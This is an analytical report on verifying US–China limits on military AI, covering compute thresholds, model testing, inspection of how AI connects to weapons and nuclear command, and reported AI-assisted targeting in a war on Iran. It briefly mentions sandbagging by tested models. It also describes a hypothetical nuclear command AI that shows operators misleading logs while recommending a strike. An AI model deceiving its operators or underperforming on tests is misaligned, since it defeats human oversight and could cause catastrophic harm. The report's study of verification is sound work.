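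Better methods also reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of capability. In *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) placed 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 tests. They estimated how much extra training compute improves models built with the same methods, and attributed the remaining improvement over time to better methods. By their central estimate, the compute needed falls to a sixth of its previous level each year. At that rate, the developer in the worked case could get the same result a year later with about 5,400 chips and 7.5 megawatts.

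This estimate is very uncertain. It rests on three families of models, and Ho and colleagues give a range from no improvement to fiftyfold:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Chips needed a year later | Power |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 3 times | 11,000 | 15 MW |
| 6 times | 5,400 | 7.5 MW |
| 50 times | 640 | 0.9 MW |

Other estimates are somewhat lower. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects several estimates of about three- to fourfold a year, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a range of two- to sixfold. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that some improvements also help large runs more than small ones. So a developer who used fewer chips each year might gain less than the table suggests. But even at threefold a year, two years of progress would reduce the number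 of chips needed for the run to about 3,600.

A fixed limit therefore becomes looser every year. With sixfold progress a year, a developer who stays just below 10²⁶ operations next year could build a system that would have taken 6 × 10²⁶ this year. Governments could lower the limit, but they would then have to monitor many more sites, including ones that do harmless work.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer published internal data on the training of the company's Claude models in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, most of the Claude models released that year, including some that set new performance records, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train. The agreement in the worked case would not have required anyone to declare those models.

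A training compute limit of 10²⁶ FLOPs could miss quite capable models if used on its own, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said, according to the Chinese technology outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). Since June, Anthropic has recommended that regulators of large AI developers use 10²⁵ instead. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, that tenfold cut would offset only about 15 months of progress.

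*backslashN's Shortform* (2026), on the forum LessWrong, called the disclosure "really bad news" for most proposed agreements that rely on compute verification. Vladimir Nesov replied that the disclosure covers only "most" models, and that Anthropic's strongest ones may well have taken more. He thought the consequences depend on how much compute the more dangerous capabilities need.

The largest training runs still use a great deal of compute. Our World in Data's highest estimate is about 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A run that size would take about 300,000 of the chips in the worked case, running for 90 days and drawing more than 400 megawatts. Compute monitoring could therefore warn that a rival was attempting a larger run than any before, but it is much less useful for detecting that a rival has caught up with last year's leaders. Outside estimates are also incomplete.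 About half of the notable models in the underlying database have no figure for training compute, and many of those are the newest leading models.

As training becomes more efficient, inspectors also have to account for chip use more exactly. If a state had a million chips of this kind, inspectors would have to account for all but about 3% of the chips' time over 90 days to rule out a secret run of 10²⁶ operations. A year later, after a sixfold gain in training efficiency, they would have to account for all but about 0.5% to rule out an equally capable model.

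*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes that AI companies log every job and the chip-hours it used. It estimates that thorough auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to mislead the auditors. That may be accurate enough for the system's intended purpose, which is to check whether companies have slowed their research. But in the imagined state, a 6% error would leave the use of 60,000 chips uncertain, almost twice as many as the original run needs.

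### What compute monitoring would miss

Most of these proposals are designed for commercial AI developers. Applying them to armed forces raises additional problems, one of which is classified data centers. If an agreement exempted these sites, one drawing 7.5 megawatts could be enough for the later run in the worked case. Including them would mean letting a rival's devices operate beside intelligence analysis and war planning. The Oxford report's jointly checked data center is meant to solve this, but Scher and Thiergart call mutually trusted computing infrastructure "a tall order".

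Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* describes a monitoring system, limited to military AI development, that would track how much compute each country uses, much as inspectors track nuclear material. The system would not cover civilian data centers, but an army can adopt a model that a company trained for civilian customers, and the military's own records would then show very little training.

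Copying is an even more basic problem, because a state that obtains a finished model by theft, purchase or public release needs no training run of its own. Scher and Thiergart suggest securing a model so that it cannot leave its data center, and then monitoring that data center closely. This might work for a new model, but it does nothing about copies that already exist. Daley similarly argues that a detection system provides information but no warning if it detects a forbidden run only after someone has trained and copied the model.

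Developers can also improve a model after pretraining, the main stage of training, in which it learns to predict text. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model practices tasks and is rewarded for good results. Kaplan's data, as Radar Digital reports them, show that three successive Claude Sonnet models, 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7, had nearly identical pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. The test settings varied, so the exact differences mean little, but the later training clearly mattered. An armed force could similarly adapt an existing model to its own intelligence reports or sensor data. Even an inspector with a correct record of the original training run would not know how capable the adapted model was.

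A state can also gain capability by using more compute when it runs a model. A model that works longer on a problem, or tries many answers and chooses among them, often does better. Daley notes that reasoning models can gain new capabilities this way without another training run. In the worked case, the 32,000 chips would be free after 90 days to run the finished model, and in a crisis a government could quickly move them from routine work to military planning. Scher and Thiergart's most promising way of preventing secret training is to restrict the flow of data in and out of small groups of chips, for example 128 at a time, so that the groups could not efficiently train a large model together. This would not prevent gains from running a model with more compute, because each group could still answer users' questions.

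To cover this gap, inspectors would have to monitor what models do every day as well as how developers train them. This is close to monitoring coupling, and it is much harder to reconcile with military secrecy than monitoring training alone.

### Testing the models themselves

Compute is an imperfect guide to capability, so states might want to test each other's models directly. Developers already test models with sets of tasks in areas such as programming or science. For tests between rivals, Scher and Thiergart identify three difficulties: both sides need to know that they are testing the right model, neither should learn the other's secrets, and the test has to measure what matters. Confidential computing may help with the first two. A protected chip could confirm that the model under test is identical to the one in use, and run only code that both governments had approved. Secure hardware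 does not solve the third, which is a scientific problem.

Inspectors can trust a good score more easily than a poor one. If a model solves difficult problems it has never seen before, without help, it has the ability to solve them. A model that fails might lack the ability, but the testers may also have given it poor instructions or the wrong tools. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) makes separate forecasts for low and high "elicitation", meaning how much effort goes into improving the instructions, tools and supporting software. The model might also be underperforming deliberately, known as sandbagging, which Harack and colleagues list among the open problems in testing.

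A state that wants to impress its rivals can show them a high score, which they will have reason to believe. But a state that has promised to limit its models under an arms control agreement has to show that they cannot do something, and its evidence will be a low score. That may not persuade a rival that already suspects cheating, just as Iraq's failure to produce weapons did not reassure Washington.

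Even honest low scores are becoming rare. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* points out that AI companies justify releasing their models partly with tests that set an upper limit on the risk. A test can do this only if the model fails some of it. Once leading models answer nearly everything correctly, the test sets only a lower limit on their abilities. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

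Outsiders could instead watch published scores for sudden progress. Ho and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data. Their method usually detected a doubling in the pace of improvement within two or three months, but it also reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average when the pace had not changed (14% to 54%, depending on the conditions). They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate. A government that treated it as proof would often accuse a rival of a breakthrough that had not happened. The method also depends on published scores, which a secret military model would not have.

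Evaluators with much better access have still been unable to publish some of their evidence. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, examined how much AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that the company removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, because it could have helped competitors. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk and list the important evidence it could not discuss. Much of the removed evidence also had several plausible interpretations.

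This arrangement resembles the third party that Coe and Vaynman considered, and it works for readers who trust METR. China would have to place the same trust in an evaluator inside an American military program, and the United States in one inside a Chinese program. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* describes plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to what its own risk assessment teams have. Governments could learn from such experiments, but an army that suspects evaluators of spying is in a very different position from a company that invites them.

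### Daley's feedback loop

Daley argues that better monitoring technology could make an agreement harder to reach, even if it reduces these difficulties. In his example, the United States and China agree to declare every training run above a certain size in advance. AI companies and operators of large computing clusters keep records that are hard to alter without detection. A jointly run technical office compares the records with lists of chips and asks for access if something doesn't match.

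These records would reveal more than whether a state is complying. A series of reports might show how often a company runs experiments, and gaps in them might show how often its chips fail. By combining the reports with satellite images, job advertisements and scientific publications, a rival could estimate when the next model would be ready or how quickly the country could mobilize its chips in a crisis. The rival could also keep the records and analyze them again years later with better AI, so a state deciding what to share has to guess what they might reveal then.

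This feeds the cycle Daley expects, in which fear of spying leads states to allow less access, which raises doubt and prompts demands for stricter checks. Better sensors and software speed up this cycle because inspectors can hope to detect more, which makes the inspected state more afraid of what it might reveal.

Daley's answer is a design requirement he calls "filterability". The system itself should separate the evidence of compliance from everything else, because a promise by inspectors to ignore what they were not supposed to see is not enough. The inspected state should also be able to check what the system collected, kept and passed on. The factory-gate sensor from the missile talks of the 1980s came close to meeting this requirement.

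An AI data center is harder to filter than a factory gate because the same chips may serve customers, researchers and intelligence agencies. Even a device that reports only whether a site stayed within a limit would build up a revealing history over time. Daley wants engineers to measure how much a system leaks when someone questions it repeatedly or combines its answers with other data. Researchers have shown how to measure and reduce such leaks in six limited tasks, but Daley calls it conjecture that this could work for a whole system facing a hostile state.

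The devices' filters also cannot control what spies learn elsewhere. This creates some tension with the six layers, because Baker and colleagues count national intelligence as one of them. The more a government relies on its spies to confirm what the devices report, the less the filters protect the other side.

Daley expects filterability only to slow the cycle, not to end it. His agreement would also be modest, since it gives warning of large training runs without limiting them. Both governments would still have to want it, and a state that expected a short lead in AI to bring lasting dominance would have little reason to warn its rival.

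### Preparing before there is an agreement

Technical work can begin while governments are far from a treaty. Daley's example is the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades developing and testing methods that later became part of the verification system for the nuclear test ban treaty. AI changes too fast for a twenty-year program, so he proposes short rounds of testing, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises or separate ones in each country. Companies, chip makers, agencies and independent scientists would find out what each method detects, what information it leaks and how quickly it gives warning.

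He also wants the parties to agree in advance on which kinds of cheating to test for, disclose who pays for the tests, and let independent groups repeat them. A trusted panel could keep sensitive methods secret but publish its conclusions and their uncertainty. These steps might prevent another argument like the one over muffled nuclear explosions, though they would not settle how much risk is acceptable.

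Panda and McKeon (2026) reach a similar view in *Trust, but P(verify)*, drawing on experience with nuclear weapons policy. They argue that uncertainty about a rival's capabilities encourages costly worst-case planning, and that good verification helps governments avoid it. They also think that people who work on AI often confuse two kinds of nuclear verification. The IAEA monitors civilian nuclear programs inside countries, whereas arms control verification checks whether states are keeping an agreement with each other. Monitoring commercial data centers for large training runs is closer to the IAEA's work, while checking a promise between Washington and Beijing about military AI would be arms control and would need its own agreed definitions and procedures.

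According to Panda and McKeon, technology has limited nuclear verification, but politics has been the main obstacle. They still recommend preparing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely, and bringing technical advisers together. They also want specialists in nuclear and AI verification to talk to each other more, and propose an expert verification exchange.

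## What it would take to check how AI is connected to weapons and command

Inspectors can learn almost nothing from counting chips about whether humans stay in charge of weapons, because that depends on coupling. Coupling includes the software that passes a model's output to other systems, the permissions that determine who or what may give a command, and the procedures for when a crew must wait for an officer. None of this needs a large building or much electricity. An administrator can change a permission in seconds, and a commander can change a procedure with a message, without changing the software the inspector saw. Mittelsteadt warns that an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term, since the owner could alter the code as soon as the inspector leaves.

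Inspectors under the 1987 INF Treaty had something much easier to measure. The treaty banned the Soviet SS-20 missile, which carried three warheads, but permitted the SS-25, which carried one and looked the same from the outside. Warheads give off neutrons, so inspectors could tell the missiles apart with a radiation detector, without opening them and with little disruption to the base. Ted Fujimoto and Jacob Benz of the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that such measurements work because trained experts can repeat them and compare the results with an objective standard.

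No instrument comparable to a neutron detector can show what an AI model will do, and Fujimoto and Benz share the UN Scientific Advisory Board's doubts about techniques for examining a model's inner workings. Even if inspectors could predict a model's behavior perfectly, they still wouldn't know how it was connected to weapons and command. The nearest equivalent to the neutron detector would be a way to measure the connection between a model and a weapon.

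### Finding AI inside a weapon system

Mittelsteadt's main proposal relies on the fact that a weapon is made up of separate subsystems. A drone, for example, has subsystems for navigation, communications, fuel, targeting and firing. To find out whether AI can fire the drone's weapons, an inspector needs to see only the firing subsystem and whatever sends it instructions. The owner opens those parts, which Mittelsteadt calls verification zones. Everything else, including the operating system, stays closed as a quarantine zone, and inspectors assume that it contains AI. The drone passes the inspection if a command to fire can come only from a verification zone that relays a person's instruction, and fails if the command can come from a quarantine zone.

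This would prove what could command the weapon on the day of the visit. It would also reveal how the weapon receives and authenticates orders, which might help a rival jam or hijack it. Mittelsteadt accepts some loss of cybersecurity in exchange for arms control, and expects states to keep their most secret technology out of the open zones. Few existing weapons can be divided this way. He thinks engineers would have to introduce the design gradually, as armed forces replace their equipment, so for years an agreement would cover only part of each arsenal.

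Engineers could keep the zones apart with a checkpoint, a short program that accepts some instructions and blocks others. An inspector could read this program in full, which is rarely possible with the rest of a weapon's code. Mittelsteadt also describes a version that would let a navigation AI send the weapon target coordinates but not the command to fire. An inspector could then correctly report that only a person can fire, even though the AI had chosen the target.

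Physical separation, or air-gapping, is simpler. If no wire or radio link connects the AI to the weapon, the AI cannot command it. Inspectors can check for cables and antennas without reading any code, so the state reveals less about how its system works. But someone can install a link in an afternoon, and even with an air gap, an officer can still read coordinates off one screen and type them into another.

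Inspectors could also look for AI chips, which are specialized for the calculations that AI models perform. Mittelsteadt considers this less intrusive than reading software, because an inspector learns little from looking at a circuit board. He recommends it only as a first check, since ordinary processors can also run AI, though usually more slowly. A small drone might not need a special chip. The result would no longer hold if the owner swapped a circuit board, or if better methods let ordinary processors do the same work.

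General-purpose AI weakens the chip check further, because a weapon can take instructions from a language model in a distant data center. Verification zones work better here, since the inspector examines which instructions the weapon will accept and does not need to find the model. But an inspector who traces a command back to an officer's login may not know whether the officer sent it, because software at headquarters might be able to use the same credentials to send an identical message. To find out, inspectors would have to trace the order inside the headquarters, where the secrets are much more sensitive than those in a firing circuit.

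### Keeping the finding up to date

After an inspection, inspectors need to know whether the software they examined is still in use. They can check this with a cryptographic hash, a calculation that turns any amount of data into a short string of characters. The same data always produce the same string, a tiny change produces a completely different one, and nobody can work backward from the string to the data. Mittelsteadt illustrates this by turning the 39,808 words of Genesis into 64 characters. Inspectors could keep the hash of a weapon's code without keeping the code, then calculate it again on the next visit and compare the two. He also imagines a device that would stay on the weapon and periodically broadcast a fresh hash.

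A matching hash proves that the code has not changed, but not that it was harmless in the first place. The device would also have to read the weapon's memory directly, because a dishonest owner could program the weapon to keep reporting the old hash. Routine software updates would change the hash too. If inspectors monitored 200 systems and each received one update a month, they would see 2,400 mismatches a year and have to investigate each one or take the owner's word for it. Leaving frequently changed files out of the hash would reduce the number of mismatches, but those files may include the permissions, where an owner could most easily tighten coupling.

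Obfuscation would give inspectors a scrambled copy of the program that runs normally but is meant to be unreadable, which they could later compare with the version in use. It reveals more than a hash, because a rival could run the copy to see what it does or look for weaknesses. When Mittelsteadt wrote in 2021, the US military's research agency, DARPA, estimated that an expert could undo the best available obfuscation in about a day.

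His last method uses the faint electromagnetic radiation that computers give off as they run code. A sensor attached to a weapon would learn the weapon's normal patterns and report unfamiliar ones, without reading any code. In DARPA-funded research on a nearly identical method, a sensor detected malicious software more than 99% of the time. Power lines, radar jamming and wear on the circuits can also change the patterns, so false alarms are a concern. If, hypothetically, one check in 1,000 gave a false alarm, checking 500 drones every hour would produce 12 false alarms a day.

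The radiation method would probably work less well for a general-purpose model. Malicious software is new code, so it produces a new pattern. But a language model performs much the same calculations whether it is summarizing a report or ranking targets, so a change in its use might barely change the pattern.

### Logs, exercises and witnesses

Armed forces could also log each recommendation an AI system makes, what the officer saw, what the officer decided and when. At the end of each day, the recorder would calculate a hash of the log and send only the hash to the rival. If a ship later fired on another, the government of the ship that fired could share that day's log, and the rival could recalculate the hash to confirm that nobody had edited the log since the hash was sent. The rival would learn almost nothing from the hashes alone, but a shared log would reveal what the ship's sensors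 detected and how quickly its crew reacted.

These logs stay useful for longer than inspection findings because every entry is dated. They may still be incomplete, since a hash cannot prove that the recorder captured everything. The owner can also refuse to open them, which would look suspicious even if the owner were only protecting secrets, as Saddam Hussein was when he kept inspectors out of his palaces.

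Fujimoto and Benz also warn that an AI system might mislead its own operators. In their hypothetical example, a nuclear command system displays logs showing proper authentication and confirmations exchanged with an ally. Internally, it has discounted the ally's confirmation, and it recommends a preemptive strike while appearing to advise restraint. The AI's own logs would be poor evidence in such a case. Separate equipment that recorded the system's inputs, its outputs and the officer's keystrokes would be more reliable, though it would not record the AI's reasoning.

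Foreign observers could attend exercises, as they already do for some conventional forces. They would see whether crews know how to work with human approval and whether the procedure still works under pressure, but they would also learn the host's tactics and reaction times. If they watched 60 simulated attacks, an officer approved every one, and the attacks were a random sample of how the force operates, they could conclude with 95% confidence that less than about 5% of attacks go ahead without an officer's approval. But the host chooses what to show, and it could keep a faster setting for war that it never uses in front of observers.

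Interviews and whistleblower programs would work on coupling much as they do on compute, with the added advantage that a weapon's crew would know if a human check were removed, because they would be told or would notice that the weapon no longer needed their input. A large force that operated this way every day would have thousands of potential witnesses, but if the change existed only as a dormant setting for wartime, perhaps a few dozen engineers and commanders would know. Governments guard access to witnesses because they know far more than an inspector needs to hear. Witnesses' knowledge also goes out of date when they change posts, and their accounts can conflict, as they still do over the Soviet Perimeter system.

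### Nuclear command and control

Human control over nuclear launch is the narrowest promise that Washington and Beijing have made, but the systems it concerns are neither small nor simple. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, separates nuclear command and control (NC2), the president's exercise of authority over nuclear operations, from NC3, the equipment, communications, procedures and people that make it possible. Shanahan, a retired US Air Force lieutenant general, lists five functions from American doctrine. The AI uses in this table are illustrative:

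| Function | What it covers | What AI might do |
|---|---|---|
| Force management | Training, deploying and maintaining nuclear forces | Predict when parts will fail |
| Planning | Preparing and revising plans for nuclear use | Propose targets or check plans for conflicts |
| Situation monitoring | Gathering and assessing information on forces, targets and world events | Combine sensor data and warn of an attack |
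| Decision-making | Assessment, review and consultation about nuclear use | Summarize the situation and compare options |
| Force direction | Carrying out decisions to launch, stop or disable weapons | Send or execute a launch order |

AI that launched weapons by itself under force direction would plainly break the 2024 Lima promise. AI could do nearly everything else in the table while a president still made the decision. In 2025, Shanahan saw no evidence that any nuclear state intended to put AI directly into NC3 or its formal decision procedures, but considered indirect use in neighboring systems "all but certain". AsiaOne's *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* (2026) cites a February 2026 assessment by Lora Saalman of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), who saw signs that the United States and China were integrating AI more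 deeply into nuclear and nuclear-related systems.

Experts disagree on how much of this is acceptable. A speaker in CSIS's *PONI Live Debate* argued that AI suits almost all of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) except automated authority to release weapons, though she admitted exaggerating a little for the debate. An article in War on the Rocks warns that AI could raise the risk of unintended escalation whether or not humans stay in the decision, because it may work too fast for people to supervise and its errors may spread unnoticed. An inspector could therefore verify a state's promise that only a human can order a launch without checking for this risk.

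Phrases such as "human in the loop" do not specify what an inspector should look for. According to the Arms Control Association's *Beyond a Human "In the Loop"*, the phrase has historically meant that a human verifies and analyzes the information the command system provides, rather than just signing off on it. FAS's *AI x Nuclear Command, Control, and Communication* (2025) reports on a workshop whose participants noted that four of the five major nuclear powers had endorsed human control without agreeing on what it means in practice. The participants also knew of no process or metrics for judging proposals to use more AI in NC3. Foreign inspectors would struggle to apply a standard that governments have not yet defined.

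The number of systems is another obstacle. The US Air Force alone has more than 100 NC3 systems. A single team that spent a week on each would need about two years, and its early findings would be out of date by the end. Many other networks and sensors feed into these systems, and Shanahan worries that leaders may not know when AI in a conventional intelligence system has shaped what they see. He wants American leaders to require disclosure whenever generative AI has contributed to an assessment that supports nuclear options. He also considers exercises and wargames crucial but insufficient, because no simulation can capture the whole enterprise in a real crisis.

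A narrower inspection could cover only the equipment that receives launch orders. A state might present a spare receiver away from its bases and use hashes to show that the deployed ones run the same software. The rival would still learn how the receiver authenticates an order, which is probably one of the last things either government would reveal. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI-nuclear nexus* (2025) notes that AI-enabled conventional weapons could target nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so knowledge of its layout is becoming more useful to an attacker.

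A country's laws give other states some evidence of how it connects AI to weapons and command, without giving them access to its systems. Section 1638 of the US defense authorization act for fiscal year 2025 calls for a human in the loop for nuclear decisions, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might*. China can read this law, and an American government that secretly ignored it would risk trouble with both Congress and China, but China would still have to trust American institutions to enforce it.

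### Inspecting the Shenzhen pledge

The clearest of Bessent's three versions of the November 2026 understanding is that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". An inspector would have to turn this sentence into separate claims. The table assumes that both navies accept inspections of their warships and keep sealed logs:

| Claim | Best evidence | What remains uncertain |
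|---|---|---|
| The operation was "major" | An agreed list of weapons, targets and numbers | Everything, until the governments agree on a list |
| A person ordered the launch | A sealed log of who gave the order and when | Whether the person or software used the account |
| The weapons could not have launched without that order | Inspection of the firing subsystem, followed by hash checks | Uninspected ships and later changes |
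| The person was able to judge the decision | Time taken, information shown, tests with false targets | What the person understood |
| Every major operation met these conditions | Witnesses and foreign intelligence | Secret systems and operations nobody noticed |

"Major" has to be defined first, because inspectors need to know which systems to examine. CNAS (2022) observed that American and Chinese nuclear command still required a human decision, whereas shipboard defense systems did not. A ship that automatically shoots down an incoming missile is presumably not launching a major operation. An automatic attack on the ship or aircraft that fired the missile is harder to classify.

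A numerical threshold would be easier to check, but also easy to avoid. If "major" meant 20 or more missiles within an hour, eight ships could fire 15 each, for a total of 120, without any ship reaching the threshold. The threshold would have to apply to the whole force's total, so inspectors would need to see the network that coordinates the ships. Such a threshold would work even less well for cyberattacks, which don't involve missiles.

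The firing subsystem is the most promising part to inspect. Suppose a navy has 50 destroyers and has secretly removed the human check on five of them. Inspectors who examined ten ships at random would have a 69% chance of finding at least one, which may be enough to deter cheating. But if the navy kept the change in a file and loaded it onto the ships only in a crisis, inspectors would find nothing even if they examined all 50.

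This kind of inspection shows that a human could be involved in an operation, but confirming that a human was involved requires a log from the operation itself. Neither an inspection nor a log can establish that a human is involved in every operation, including those by units the rival doesn't know about.

### Approval in seconds

The word "involved" raises another problem, because an officer who presses "approve" a few seconds after a recommendation appears satisfies the pledge's wording. But the point of keeping a human in charge is presumably that someone with knowledge the machine lacks can notice errors and refuse the recommendation. That person needs time and independent information to do this.

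Annett and Giordano (2026), in *Synthesized Command & Control*, argue that asking an overseer to approve or veto a specific strike proposed by an AI comes far too late in the process. By then, software may have filtered the data and excluded possible targets, so the officer can only accept or reject an option shaped by those earlier selections. IAPS's *AI Decision Support Systems* similarly warns that these systems can lead to misidentified targets or unintended escalation "even where a human remains formally in control".

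Logs would not always reveal hurried review. For example, two officers might each review 300 recommendations without rejecting any correct ones. Officer A's system is wrong 5% of the time, so it makes 15 errors. A hurries, catching three and approving the other 12. Officer B's system is wrong 1% of the time, so it makes three errors, and B catches them all. Both logs show 297 approvals and three rejections.

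The time each officer took would be a clue to how carefully they reviewed the decision, but not proof. B might approve quickly after studying the area all morning, and A might stare at each screen for a minute without learning anything. If the two governments required a minimum delay, inspectors could check for it in a short piece of code, but a hurried officer could let the time pass without reviewing anything. The delay also wouldn't work for missile defense, where a crew may have only seconds.

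A better test would be to slip false targets into an exercise and count how many the officer rejects. Airports test their baggage screeners this way, by adding images of weapons to X-rays of harmless bags. A would probably catch about a fifth of the false targets, and B nearly all of them. But the results would show foreign observers which kinds of deception work against the system, so a navy would have good reason to run the test in private and publish at most a score.

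The human role can also shrink slowly. Fujimoto and Benz expect competition to favor faster systems until meaningful oversight becomes impractical, perhaps without a government ever deciding to remove the human. Shorter review times and fewer rejections in a log kept over several years might be signs of this, though fewer rejections could also mean that the AI had improved.

### The Brookings proposals

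In September 2026, before Xi's visit to Washington, the Brookings Institution published *Advancing human control of military AI*, which contains separate American and Chinese proposals for narrowing these promises. Melanie Sisson of Brookings and Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University wrote them after taking part in an unofficial dialogue that Brookings and Tsinghua University have run since 2019. The proposals overlap but do not form a single draft agreement.

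According to AsiaOne, Sisson argued that only humans should be able to start AI-enabled cyberattacks on the other country's NC3 or strategically important infrastructure. Jiang proposed that AI should never independently decide to use nuclear weapons or attack nuclear command systems, and he also wanted protection for energy, finance and healthcare. He called for a military hotline for AI incidents and a shared definition of "meaningful human control", so that the two countries could not use the same term to justify different degrees of autonomy. Neither government had publicly endorsed the proposals when they appeared.

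Sisson's rule is clearer than the Shenzhen pledge because it names the targets and does not depend on the word "major". It would still be very hard to verify. A country under cyberattack might not know whether a person ordered the attack or an autonomous system malfunctioned, exceeded its instructions or fell under someone else's control. Sealed logs could help the attacking government prove that the attack was a mistake, if it was willing to show its rival how its cyber weapons work.

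Jiang's shared definition would help with every method, since inspectors need to know what they are testing for, but progress has been slow. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that the American and Chinese teams decided to write parallel glossaries because each needed to know precisely what the other meant. Modern Diplomacy's *Preventing Blind Trust* (2025) found that after about six years of dialogue the teams had no agreed glossary, and that "meaningful human control" was not among the American terms. A 2025 opinion article in Breaking Defense suggested that Trump and Xi instruct their governments to work out how to implement and verify human control of nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding has since extended the promise of human control to other operations, but there is no public sign that this work has begun.

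### Enforceable limits or norms

Lamberth and Scharre consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but think verifiable limits are possible for some uses. They argue that states could prohibit particular applications if it were clear which uses were banned and each state could verify that the others were complying. Mittelsteadt's methods suggest how a state might verify compliance for a drone, though he describes them as possibilities for engineers to develop. His radiation sensor and hashing device were theoretical when he proposed them.

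Others expect only norms for now. Shanahan thinks formal agreements against AI-authorized launches are unlikely in the near term, and recommends clear public statements and continued dialogue. Fujimoto and Benz want AI researchers to develop verification tools, but they concede that it may be too early for AI arms control, and they expect military AI to be even harder to verify than biological weapons.

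The pessimists seem right about general-purpose AI in headquarters and intelligence work, where officers and software share networks and roles change from week to week. Lamberth and Scharre's view is more plausible for a fixed connection in a purpose-built weapon, such as the link that lets a ship fire at targets on land. Rivals might even want such a limit out of self-interest. Fujimoto and Benz suggest that each country could insist on human control of the other's forces because a fully autonomous enemy would be more dangerous.

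Sealed logs need the least agreement in advance. A navy could start keeping them without a treaty or foreign inspectors, and could also use them to investigate accidents. The two governments would only have to agree on how to exchange the daily hashes, and could decide later when a log should be opened.

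## What outsiders can learn from AI already used in war

No government lets a rival inspect its military AI, but journalists, lawyers and UN investigators have spent much of 2026 trying to find out how the United States used one such system in its war on Iran. They worked from satellite images, video, missile fragments and conversations with officials. Their findings give some idea of how much a foreign government could learn about coupling without inspectors or sealed logs.

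### Maven in the war on Iran

The system is the Maven Smart System, a decision support system built by the American company Palantir. More than 100,000 personnel use it, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026), in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. In outline, a strike planned with Maven goes through these steps:

1. Military databases, satellite images and other intelligence supply a pool of possible targets.
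2. Maven combines the data and recommends which targets to strike first.
3. Maven helps planners choose a weapon for each target.
4. A commander approves or rejects the strike.
5. A ship, aircraft or ground unit carries it out.

Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior American officials on Maven's role in choosing targets and weapons. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* describes how planners click, drag and drop within a single program, which reduces hours or days of work to minutes.

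Maven reportedly also used a general-purpose model, Anthropic's Claude. The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets, but works with Maven and other software to identify "points of interest" for intelligence officers. It is hard to say how much this differs from creating targets, because an officer who receives a list of 50 such buildings will probably look for targets there first.

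American and Israeli forces attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. With Maven's help, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month, according to O'Connor (2026), in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds, but the time spent examining each one depends on how many people were reviewing them. If ten officers had reviewed them all that day, working around the clock, each target would have received about 14 minutes. With 100 officers, it would have received almost two and a half hours. Planners may also have chosen many of the targets before the war, which would fit the drop to roughly 400 a day for the rest of the month.

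A foreign government that counted explosions would therefore learn how fast American forces were striking, but not how much checking came before each strike.

### The strike on the Minab school

One target on the first day was the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran. It stood next to a base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), part of Iran's armed forces.

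Outsiders identified the weapon from public evidence. The investigative group Bellingcat geolocated a video of a Tomahawk cruise missile hitting the base, and munitions experts judged that photographed fragments were consistent with a Tomahawk, according to the law and security publication Just Security. Of the countries fighting, only the United States was known to have Tomahawks. The number of munitions remains unsettled. Just Security describes three strikes on the school, other reports mention two missiles, and an Associated Press reconstruction in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) lists the number among the remaining mysteries.

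In March, President Trump said he thought Iran was responsible for the strike on the girls' school. Two officials cited in The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) said a preliminary American military inquiry had found the United States responsible. Egypt Independent reports that, according to lawmakers, a general from outside Central Command, the American headquarters for the Middle East, submitted a first version of the findings in April and Central Command has held it since. In May, the head of Central Command, Admiral Brad Cooper, said the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026). Members of Congress demanded the findings in July (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, 2026). O'Connor wrote on November 26 that the Pentagon had yet to release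 the full findings.

A fact-finding mission appointed by the UN Human Rights Council published its own report in September. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, which rules out a stray missile or spillover from the attack on the base. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime, and that the White House and the State Department rejected the report. The mission had written to Washington three times and received no answer (Shalev, 2026, *U.N. Fact-Finders Accuse America of War Crimes in Iran*).

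The death toll also varies between sources:

| Origin of the figure | Reported by | Killed | Children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press, March | The Intercept | At least 175 | Most |
| Press, May | Bloomberg Government | About 180 | Not given |
| Iranian state media | Gulf News | 168 | Most |
| Minab's prosecutor | Shalev | 156 | 120 |
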